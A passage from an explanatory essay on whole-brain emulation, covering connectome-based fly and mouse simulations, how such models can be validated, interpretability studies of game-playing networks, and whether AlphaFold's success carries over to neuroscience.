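With the valence fixed, shuffled wiring did about as well as real wiring, so the navigation came from the rule. The real network contributed by producing a large positive valence, which the shuffled one failed to do. Muñoz Arias had to fill some gaps in the published description, and the rebuilt version reached fewer sources than the original, so the two simulations are not identical. But the original used the same kind of rule, so it's hard to see how its network could have contributed much more to navigation.

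Muñoz Arias also ran the female map and a map of a male fly in simulated bodies to see what each could do without such help. In both, sugar on the tip of the proboscis made it extend, and pushing a leg joint activated motor neurons that resisted the push. The leg reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. But neither network could hold the body upright, make it walk on six legs or keep it level in flight. For walking and stable flight, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, which the networks could steer.

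According to the paper, the cause may be familiar gaps in the maps, such as unknown connection strengths and missing neuromodulation, or a simulated body that doesn't move quite like a real one. The male and female maps also gave different results. An approaching object triggered a takeoff signal only in the male network, perhaps partly because much of the female map's left visual system is still unlabeled.

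Another option is to train the network to move. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into the structure of a controller for simulated walking and flight. Such work can show that a fly's wiring is a good starting point for a controller, but not that the learned settings resemble those of a fly.

### A piece of a mouse brain, and a simulated cortex

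Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The best map so far, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, around 0.2% of the brain's volume, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before preserving the tissue, the researchers recorded activity from about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. The dataset is unusually valuable because it combines wiring with activity. Other researchers have used the recordings to train predictive brain models. Asimov Press notes that the wiring is still being proofread.

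The largest detailed simulation of a mouse brain doesn't use such a map. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes how Japanese researchers and the Allen Institute simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model has almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. It divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments to represent its branches, whereas Shiu's model treats each neuron as a single point.

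The researchers built the model by combining databases of cell types and of the connections between brain regions. These databases constrain how many connections there should be and roughly where they go, but don't identify the synapses of any particular mouse, so the university's announcement is misleading when it calls the model a "virtual copy".

The team's main achievement was speed. According to GeekWire, Fugaku needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, while models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state. The model has no plasticity or neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that getting such a model to run doesn't make it complete or accurate.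 He thinks Fugaku could also hold a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but said that making such models realistic would take much more experimental data.

### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of about a cubic millimeter of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The sample contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, and is roughly a millionth of a brain.

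Simulations have already included as many neurons as a human brain. A team at Fudan University described one in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). It ran far slower than a real brain and has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron. Asimov Press estimates that real neurons have five to ten times as many. The team extrapolated the wiring from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of one researcher's brain. MRI can show thick bundles of fibers between regions, but it is much too coarse to show a single neuron.

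In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They also started from MRI scans. To save memory, they developed a way to calculate each synapse when the program needs it instead of storing them all.

A simulation can discard its synapses and recreate them later when they come from a formula rather than from measurements of a brain. The formula produces random-looking connections, but they are the same every time it starts from the same number. A measured connectome couldn't be compressed this way unless someone discovered rules that predict each connection. A model with formula-generated synapses therefore contains little information about any real brain.

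Feng and colleagues focused on running the program efficiently. They measured 24 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the peak arithmetic speed of the computers they used. Such low percentages are normal for this kind of work, where moving data is the bottleneck. The average message was only 357 bytes, and network links work best with messages of several thousand bytes.

A team at the Jülich research center in Germany has shown that a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons, could run on its supercomputer JUPITER. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, argues that large networks can do things that small ones can't, according to Futurism. A mathematician at the University of Sussex replied that even simulations of this size don't amount to building brains. They could both be right, since a large network may help researchers study effects that depend on size even if its connections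 are not those of a real brain.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The idea of generating connections from rules predates these machines. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, which used an IBM supercomputer to simulate a small column of rat cortex down to the ion channels. In 2009 he said it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years.

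In 2015 the Blue Brain Project published a model of about a third of a cubic millimeter of rat cortex, with around 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had measured the shapes and electrical behavior of a sample of neurons and used rules to predict the connections they had not measured. The model reproduced several laboratory results that the team had not tuned it to match. Defenders said the project's purpose was to show that such rules could be good enough to make measuring every synapse unnecessary. Critics answered that the model had revealed little about what the cortex does.

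Markram also helped launch the Human Brain Project, which the European Union began funding in 2013. The project planned to spend about €1 billion over ten years, and its best-known goal was to simulate the whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its narrow aims and its management. The project then changed its leadership and put more effort into shared tools. It ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million without producing a working copy of a human brain.

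The Human Brain Project produced a detailed atlas of the brain, a platform called EBRAINS for sharing data and software, and personalized brain models that doctors have tested for planning epilepsy surgery. Its defenders say people should judge it by these results, since it had stopped treating a complete simulation as its main goal. That reasonably defends the later spending, but not the original promise of a complete simulation. The Fugaku model has about 300 times as many neurons as Blue Brain's 2015 model, yet its builders still lack the measurements needed to make it an accurate copy.

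### When do researchers expect to succeed?

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, published his own forecasts in Asimov Press in 2026. He thinks researchers could accurately emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years, and that this would probably cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

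Schons gives these estimates wide margins. The mouse brain could take ten years longer and the human brain 20 to 50 years longer, which extends the human forecast to the end of the century. Costs could easily be ten times higher. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, without any one person's memories. He also doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as some people hope, because chemistry and physics limit how fast researchers can prepare, image and record from living tissue.

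In its May 2026 article, the Allen Institute gives the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human brain. This isn't independent support, because the article describes the report that Schons led and that Arkhipov and Shiu helped write.

Eon has a much shorter schedule. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which would mean by early 2028. By then, a US National Institutes of Health program aims to have scanned about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain, and it expects to need until 2033 just to build the infrastructure for mapping a whole one. Eon would therefore have to map a mouse brain far faster than that program or estimate most of the connections. The Fugaku team's work suggests that estimating them could give Eon a running simulation by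 2028, but it would not be a copy of a mouse's brain.

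## How could anyone tell that a copy or an explanation of a brain is right?

The rules of Go determine who has won, and anyone can check the result by counting the score. If Eon runs a simulated mouse brain in 2028, checking whether it is a faithful copy will be harder.

It is hard to tell whether a model of a brain is right, partly because researchers have no complete recording of any brain to compare it with. Even with a perfect recording, they would have to decide how much difference to allow, because a brain never does exactly the same thing twice and a faithful copy should differ a little from the recording. They would also have to decide whether the model should match individual spikes, average firing rates or only behavior. A model might be accurate by one of these standards and badly wrong by another.

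### Why matching outputs is weak evidence

A language model trained on a diary shows how little outputs can reveal about a brain. Someone who wrote 300 words a day for 50 years would produce about 5.5 million words, or 33 megabytes of text. A list of the connections in the writer's brain would be about 14 million times as long, which gives a rough idea of how much the diary leaves out.

Predicting held-back pages is an easy test for a model trained on the rest of the diary. All the pages have the same author, habits and subjects, so the model might do very well using only patterns in the text. Questions about things the diary never mentions are a harder test. Similarly, Zanichelli and colleagues grade models partly on whether they still behave correctly in situations unlike those used to build them.

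### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a model they knew was wrong, to see how convincing it could look. They connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly's body, a few months after Eon released its video of a simulated fly.

In the fly's body, 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles are changing. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether each one normally detects touch, smell or something else. Activity then spread through the worm's 302 neurons. The researchers set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and used the sending neuron's neurotransmitter to determine whether the connection excites or inhibits. None of these settings changed during training.

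The researchers trained only the last stage, an artificial network called the decoder, which turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 motors that move the fly's legs. They used reinforcement learning, with the recorded leg movements of real flies as the target.

The simulated fly walked with realistic joint angles and coordination between its legs. But a worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues concluded that realistic behavior doesn't require realistic biology, and that we can learn nothing about worms or flies from their model.

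*The digital sphinx* suggests that the worm's wiring merely gave the decoder a rich mixture of signals to work with, and that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but it doesn't test this. In the paper's public reviews, one reviewer asked to see the worm's wiring replaced with a shuffled version, a random network or some simpler system. Leaving out this control is a serious omission in a paper about careless modeling. Muñoz Arias's work on the odor-seeking fly shows how informative such a control can be.

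Two reviewers also doubted that the model was as meaningless as its makers said. A worm crawls by bending its body in waves, and walking needs a rhythm too, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful one. One of the reviewers suspected that worm wiring would do worse at a task such as navigating by sight. Brunton and colleagues report that the worm neurons were active in cycles because the stepping legs kept sending them signals, which suggests that at least some of the rhythm came from the body. Finding out how much would require the missing controls. Even if the worm's circuits did help, the model would not walk for the same reasons as a fly.

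The same reviewer raised a harder problem. Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was absurd, but a team that put a fly's wiring into a fly's body wouldn't know in advance whether its model was meaningless. The reviewer asked whether anything in the trained model itself could have revealed that it was meaningless, and the paper doesn't offer a way to tell.

### A chip that engineers already understood

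Researchers can check their methods on a machine they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording did this with the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console.

Another team had already removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so this map was enough to build a simulation that could run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, with nobody playing, and treated the games as three behaviors of an animal. The simulation let them record every transistor at every moment.

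They first imitated experiments in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.)

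None of the 186 transistors has a job specific to *Donkey Kong*. For example, a small circuit might add two binary digits and produce a carry when both are 1. If one game adds 1 and 1 while it starts up and another doesn't, a broken carry will stop only the first game. That game does depend on the circuit, but the circuit's job is to add, whichever game is running.

Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate changes with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line. They counted a spike whenever a transistor switched on, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting it. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game, as the brightness did.

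Other methods gave equally plausible results. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only byproducts of the computation. Software that groups cells by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip physically has only one. An analysis of all the transistors together did find the clock that synchronizes the chip and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of how the chip works, but they don't explain how it computes.

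An engineering student would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, perhaps by adding two stored numbers, and moves on to the next. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. None of the analyses came close to this explanation, even though the researchers had complete data and a working copy of the chip.

Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this applies to brains. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike a chip, a brain doesn't respond identically every time. It also has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and it changes as it learns. A chip can run any program, but in the brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador of Cold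 Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic. He said the paper expressed something most thoughtful people believed but hadn't said aloud, and Koch liked its "message of humility".

Sejnowski's point about software is the strongest. *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders* differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor, so nobody could have found the difference by damaging transistors. In a brain, learning changes the synapses, so damage could reveal more. The neuroscientist Romain Brette also objects to treating the brain as a programmable computer, though without discussing the chip study. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), Brette argues that no user can set a brain's synapses at will, because they change through their own biological processes.

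Some of the other differences make a brain harder to study than the chip. Spare circuits can hide what a damaged part normally does, and variation adds noise to every measurement. Jonas and Kording accept that their experiments would have worked better if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition. The laser experiments on the worm's response to touch succeeded partly because biologists could isolate one simple behavior. So the chip study shows that neuroscience's methods can produce convincing patterns that explain very little, not that they always fail. This problem is hard to notice in a system that nobody understands yet.

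### Networks with every weight in view

Game-playing networks are in some ways a better comparison, because nobody designed their circuits. Training, through self-play or another method, set the strengths of the connections between their units, called weights. Researchers can read every weight, record every unit and repeat an experiment exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess ideas in AlphaZero's network. They used probes, simple formulas that try to predict a concept from the network's activity. A concept might be how freely one side's pieces can move. For each concept, the researchers took up to 100,000 chess positions, calculated the concept's value c in each, and recorded the 16,384 activity values z in one layer of the network. They then fitted

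g(z) = w · z + b

where the weights w and the constant b make the prediction g as close to c as possible. The method favors formulas in which most of the weights are zero, so that the probe can't do much work of its own. Finally, they scored the probe on 30,000 new positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, then r² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

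A probe of the tenth of the 20 layers in AlphaZero's network could predict the chess program Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network seems to compute at least one move ahead even without search. Early in training, its evaluation of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important later. AlphaZero had therefore developed representations close to many human concepts without training on human games. But the probes barely detected some other concepts, many of them about pawns.

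A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may instead have detected something that usually accompanies the concept, much as the chip's transistors seemed to respond to brightness. McGrath and colleagues say their results are far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero.

In a later study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people might not have. They searched its network for patterns of activity that went with particular plans, and kept those that were missing from human games and could be taught to another program. They then tried to teach the ideas to four grandmasters. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

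| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together the players gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first, and the study had no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. One player solved a puzzle in the first test but missed another based on the same idea after the lesson. Still, the players' comments suggest that they learned something. One had overlooked a bishop move that provokes a weakness in the opponent's pawns, and called it "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

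The grandmasters learned useful chess from AlphaZero without learning how its network produces its moves, just as people learn from human champions without knowing anything about the champions' neurons.

The best explanation of a game-playing network so far is of one that plays Sokoban, a much simpler game in which the player pushes boxes around a small maze until each one stands on a target. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid laid over the maze. In many of them, high activity on a square means that a box or the player will later move from there in a particular direction. These moves form paths, which the network extends forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activity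 spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Erasing the stored activity in the 59 channels that hold paths cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. When they altered the path channels to suggest a different move, the network made that move 88% of the time. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 mazes, but it solved a 40-by-40 maze after they strengthened the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4. An explanation passes a demanding test when researchers can use it to improve a system in conditions it never trained on. Yet 21 of the 96 channels remain unlabeled, even though the work built on several earlier studies of the same kind of network.

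Finding an algorithm inside a network may not be enough to predict its behavior, either. Earlier researchers had shown that the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, looks ahead to future moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final layer chose a wrong one. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but later layers shifted the choice toward safer moves. When the researchers counteracted this shift, the network recovered the right move in 71.7% of such puzzles.

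Newer methods can trace individual decisions in more detail. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated a Leela network with units that are easier to interpret. Three chess players rated how consistently each unit responded to one kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two types of new unit averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. In one position where White can checkmate immediately, the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture a higher one, apparently because it put too much weight on defending another pawn. Lin and colleagues still call the understanding of Leela's internal computation incomplete.

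Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to explain why a chess program prefers one move to another. Each explanation had to be a rule that is true of positions following the better move and false of positions following the worse one. They tested the rules on 24 new positions in three groups of eight. In one group, a player had made the better move but then lost the advantage through a later mistake. Each rule's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

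With a simple request, the models averaged between 3% and 17%. One rule, that Black had a pawn on a certain square, was true but irrelevant. Press and Golubev then had the models compile general rules in advance, which raised the best average to 29.6%. Tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%. A rule can do worse than a coin toss because the positions in a group resemble one another, so a bad rule tends to get most of them wrong together. Press and Golubev acknowledge that even a perfect score wouldn't show that the rule matches the program's own reasoning.

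Full access to a system does not by itself give understanding. Neuroscientists who measured everything in the brain would still have to do most of the work of explaining it, and the brain is much larger than the system in the Sokoban study. But access does make explanations easier to check, and that study shows how much good interventions can achieve.

### Tests for a brain model

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to judge brain models by how well they predict brain activity, how they respond to interventions, and how they behave in a body. The reviews of the digital sphinx add controls with shuffled or random wiring. A wrong model could pass any one of these tests.

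| Test | What researchers compare | How a wrong model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out activity | Predictions with recordings not used to fit the model | Different settings produce the same activity |
| Interventions | The effects of silencing or activating neurons in the model and the animal | The model fails only for combinations nobody tried |
| Behavior in a body | The movements of a simulated and a real animal | A trained decoder does the work, as in the digital sphinx |
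| Random wiring | Results with the real and the shuffled connections | The real wiring helps only in some crude way |

Activity prediction is the easiest test to standardize. Researchers have introduced the first shared benchmarks, in which a model uses past recordings and the wiring to predict what the neurons do next, so teams can compare scores on the same data. But if the test recordings come from the same animal doing the same things, a good score doesn't show that the model would work for other animals or other behavior.

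Predicting the effects of interventions is a more demanding test of a model, especially when researchers publish the prediction before the experiment. Zanichelli and colleagues propose using the connectome to plan experiments that measure how strongly neurons influence one another. Researchers can't test every combination of neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so there are 45,451 ways to silence two and about 4.5 million ways to silence three. A fly has nearly ten billion pairs of neurons. Researchers have to choose a sample, and they learn most from experiments for which rival models make different predictions.

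Testing a brain model in a body can reveal problems that recordings miss, because the model's own movements change what it senses next. The test is convincing only if researchers base the links between brain and body on measurements and don't train the model on the behavior they are testing. The test should also run long enough to show whether the model can learn, since a model with fixed synapses might match an animal for a minute but remember nothing the next day. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years.

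A fair test of the wiring compares it with a shuffled version that gets the same training and tuning. If the shuffled version does equally well, the real wiring doesn't explain the result. If it does worse, researchers still have to find out why, as Muñoz Arias did with the odor-seeking fly.

A model that passed all four tests would be a strong candidate for a faithful copy, but the field has not agreed on pass marks. An explanation has to do more. Jonas and Kording mention two practical standards for it: whether someone can use it to repair a broken system, and whether they can describe a part accurately enough that an artificial replacement would work in its place.

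## Does AlphaFold show that biology yields to the methods that won at Go?

The success of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best reason to think that the success at Go will carry over to the brain. Proteins evolved, as brains did, and nobody has a short set of rules for working out how each one folds. Biologists had been trying to predict their shapes for 50 years when the program succeeded in 2020.

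Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, says he knew as soon as AlphaGo won in Seoul that the technology was ready for scientific problems. But AlphaFold did not learn by self-play, and this difference matters a great deal for efforts to reverse-engineer or recreate the brain.

### What makes a problem suitable for AI?

Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, gave three criteria for a problem that suits AI:

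- It has a massive combinatorial search space, so the possible solutions combine many small choices and are far too numerous to check one by one.
- It has a clear objective to optimize.
- It comes with a lot of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

Go meets all three criteria. It has 10¹⁷⁰ positions, every game has a winner, and the rules serve as a perfect simulator. The criteria also cover problems outside games, because data can replace a simulator.

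A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds, and its folded shape largely determines what it can do. Levinthal estimated that a typical protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. A chain of 150 amino acids can turn at roughly 300 angles, and if each angle could take ten values, there would be 10³⁰⁰ combinations. A computer that tried a trillion shapes per second would need 10²⁸⁸ seconds to try them all, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

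Proteins can fold within milliseconds, which is too fast for a random search through possible shapes. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, a quantity that physical systems tend to reduce. Hassabis cites free energy as the kind of objective that a natural system can provide. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on how closely its predicted shapes matched measured ones, which is easier to check than free energy.

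The measured shapes came from biologists who had spent decades determining about 170,000 structures and collecting them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. (Hassabis puts the number at 150,000 in a published conversation, Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*.) A single structure could take years of laboratory work.

Evolution supplied a second kind of data: the slightly different versions of the same protein found in related species. The differences contain clues to the protein's shape. Suppose the 20th amino acid in a chain is positively charged and attracts the negatively charged 85th. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the other. When two positions keep changing together across many species, they probably touch in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

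The field also had a trustworthy test. Since 1994 the biologist John Moult has run CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. A prediction was useful to experimenters only if its average error was less than one ångström, about the width of an atom. Accuracy barely improved for a decade before DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in 2018. Two years later AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy, and the organizers declared the problem solved.

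### How AlphaFold 2 learned

To predict a protein's structure, AlphaFold 2 first looks up related sequences and arranges them in a table, with one sequence per row and matching positions in the same column. It builds a second table with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein's chain. The network repeatedly updates each table using the other, and each entry in the second table comes to represent where its two positions lie relative to each other.

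DeepMind designed the network to make geometrically consistent answers easy to learn. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart, so the network updates each pair using the other two sides of such triangles. Another part of the network turns the tables into positions in space. The program then feeds its answer back through the network several times to refine it.

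During training, DeepMind compared each prediction with the measured structure and adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the error. The program had no opponent. The closest step to self-play came when a trained version predicted about 350,000 structures that nobody had measured. DeepMind kept the most confident predictions and mixed them with measured structures to train the final version. This helped, but the earlier version had also learned from measured structures, so its predictions extended that information to new sequences without replacing the measurements.

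Hassabis describes AlphaGo and AlphaFold as learning a model and using it to guide a search through an enormous space. AlphaGo literally searches, following thousands of possible lines of play before each move. AlphaFold 2 mostly predicts a structure directly and refines it a few times. Both programs use neural networks and share a general strategy, but AlphaFold's success is evidence for learning from good measurements, not for self-play.

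### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

Levinthal's puzzle was how a protein finds its shape so quickly. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without solving that puzzle, because nothing in its training makes its refinement steps resemble the stages of real folding.

Hassabis calls AlphaFold 2's output a "static snapshot". Many proteins change shape as they work, and some have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3 predicts how a protein binds to another molecule, such as DNA or a drug. But one interaction in a cell sets off others in long cascades, so knowing the shape of a protein such as RHEB, Myers's example, would not by itself reveal its effects in the cell.

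Even so, the predictions are very useful. DeepMind released structures for all 200 million proteins known to science, and more than three million researchers have used them. Hassabis wants to simulate a chain of reactions next, then a yeast cell and eventually a whole organism, so a brain is several stages away in his own plan.

### Can a computer learn any pattern in nature?

In the Nobel lecture, Hassabis also made the much broader conjecture that any pattern found in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer instead of a quantum one. It is efficient if its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰.

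His reason is that most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time. He gives the behavior of a cell, the shape of a mountain and the orbit of a planet as examples. A process that produces such stability should have regularities that a neural network can learn. Training the network may take an enormous amount of computing, but afterward it can answer new questions quickly, as AlphaFold does in seconds.

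If the conjecture is true, the brain should be learnable too. Hassabis offers the conjecture as an open question, and when Manyika asks about the known limits of computation, he agrees that they restrict what this approach can do. Other objections matter more for the brain than these limits do.

Chaos is one. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until they dominate. A standard example is the rule

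xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

which turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. A small error in x doubles, on average, at every step. If someone measures the first number to within a billionth, the forecast is worthless after about 30 steps, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more. Yet a program could learn the rule itself from a handful of values. Even the orbits of the planets, one of Hassabis's examples, are chaotic over many millions of years.

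So the conjecture may hold for learning a system's rules but not for predicting exactly what the system will do. This is less of a problem for brain emulation than it first seems, because a faithful copy has to follow the same rules as the original but doesn't have to fire every spike at the same moment.

A shortage of data is a more serious objection. An algorithm can use computing time efficiently and still need measurements that nobody can make. Some kinds of data would also be insufficient in any amount. For example, no learning algorithm could distinguish the three-neuron circuits A and C using only recordings of their firing rates.

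The word "pattern" also makes the conjecture hard to refute. If an algorithm fails to learn something, a defender can reply that there was no pattern to learn. By this standard, the chance details of a person's wiring might count as noise, though the person's memories may depend on them. A structure's survival shows that it works, but it may still be too complex to learn from the measurements available.

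Finally, a program may learn to predict a system without giving anyone an explanation of it. This is a reason not to treat such a model as the end of neuroscience, though it doesn't count against the conjecture, which is only about producing a model.

### How the brain scores

Whether the brain meets Hassabis's criteria depends on the goal. Besides explaining and emulating brains, researchers try to predict neural activity without reproducing its causes.

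| Goal | Huge search space? | Clear objective? | Enough data or a good simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity | Yes, the possible settings of a network | Yes, the error on new recordings | Partly, for some brain areas and conditions |
| Emulating a brain | Yes, the possible properties of every neuron and synapse | Partly, because researchers disagree about what must match | No, not for any animal |
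| Explaining a brain | Yes, the possible explanations | No agreed measure | No, only a few well-explained circuits |

Prediction comes closest to protein folding. Researchers can hide part of a recording, ask a model to fill it in and calculate the error.

To emulate brains the way AlphaFold predicts protein structures, a program would need data from many brains in which researchers had measured wiring, cell properties and activity together. Researchers don't have a complete set of these measurements for any brain. They could make more progress by dividing the problem. For example, a program might learn to predict a neuron's electrical behavior from its shape and chemistry, because one brain contains thousands of neurons that could each serve as a training example.

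Explanation is the furthest away. AlphaFold learned from 170,000 protein sequences with known structures, but neuroscientists have no similar collection of brains with known explanations. To build one, they would also have to agree on what counts as an explanation. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) proposes that AI could help produce a new, "functionally grounded" definition of understanding. If researchers could measure understanding this way, a program could at least try to improve its score. But a measure based only on prediction would treat explaining a brain and predicting it as the same goal, and many neuroscientists dispute that they are.

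### Why self-play can't supply the missing facts

AlphaGo Zero made its own data, so one might suggest running a brain model billions of times and training a better model on the results.

Self-play works in Go because the rules define the game. Two copies of a program that follow the rules are playing real Go, however badly, so each result adds a true fact about Go. A run of a brain model shows only what follows from the model's assumptions, which may be wrong about the brain.

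Suppose a team models a small circuit with the settings of circuit A, but the animal has those of circuit C. In the model, silencing the inhibitory neuron raises the motor neuron's rate from 10 spikes per second to 20. In the animal, it would rise to 50. The team could run the model a million times and get 20 every time, and a second model trained on those runs would also predict 20. The team could correct the error with one experiment on the animal, but not with more computing.

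MuZero also needed a working copy of each game to correct its learned model during training. The equivalent for a brain is a living animal, which researchers can't reset or speed up.

Physicists know the equations that govern atoms, so an accurate brain simulator is possible in principle. But it would be far too slow to run, and someone would still have to measure the atoms' starting positions. Hassabis's criterion requires a simulator that is both accurate and efficient, and for brains, researchers have to give up one or the other.

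Running a brain model can still save a lot of work by showing which experiments are worth doing, though researchers need to do those experiments in an animal to confirm the result. Stanford Medicine (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias as saying that an accurate model allows many more experiments, and that researchers can then test the most promising ones in a real brain.

### A predictive model of the mouse's visual cortex

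If self-play can't help, researchers have to rely on data, as AlphaFold did. Several groups are now betting tens of millions of dollars on this approach. They train foundation models on recordings of brain activity. A foundation model is a large network that learns from a broad collection of data and then adapts to new tasks. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) names Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink among those that released or began building such models in 2026.

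Tolias's group produced the best-known example. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues showed videos to 14 awake mice and recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex. They built a network with four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to calculate what it can see, and another accounts for its running speed and pupil size. The core, much the largest part, turns this information into a list of visual features. The readout predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one place in the image.

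Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts. This makes sense because different mice have similar visual systems, so the network doesn't have to relearn everything from one animal.

They measured accuracy with a normalized correlation:

CC_norm = CC / CC_max

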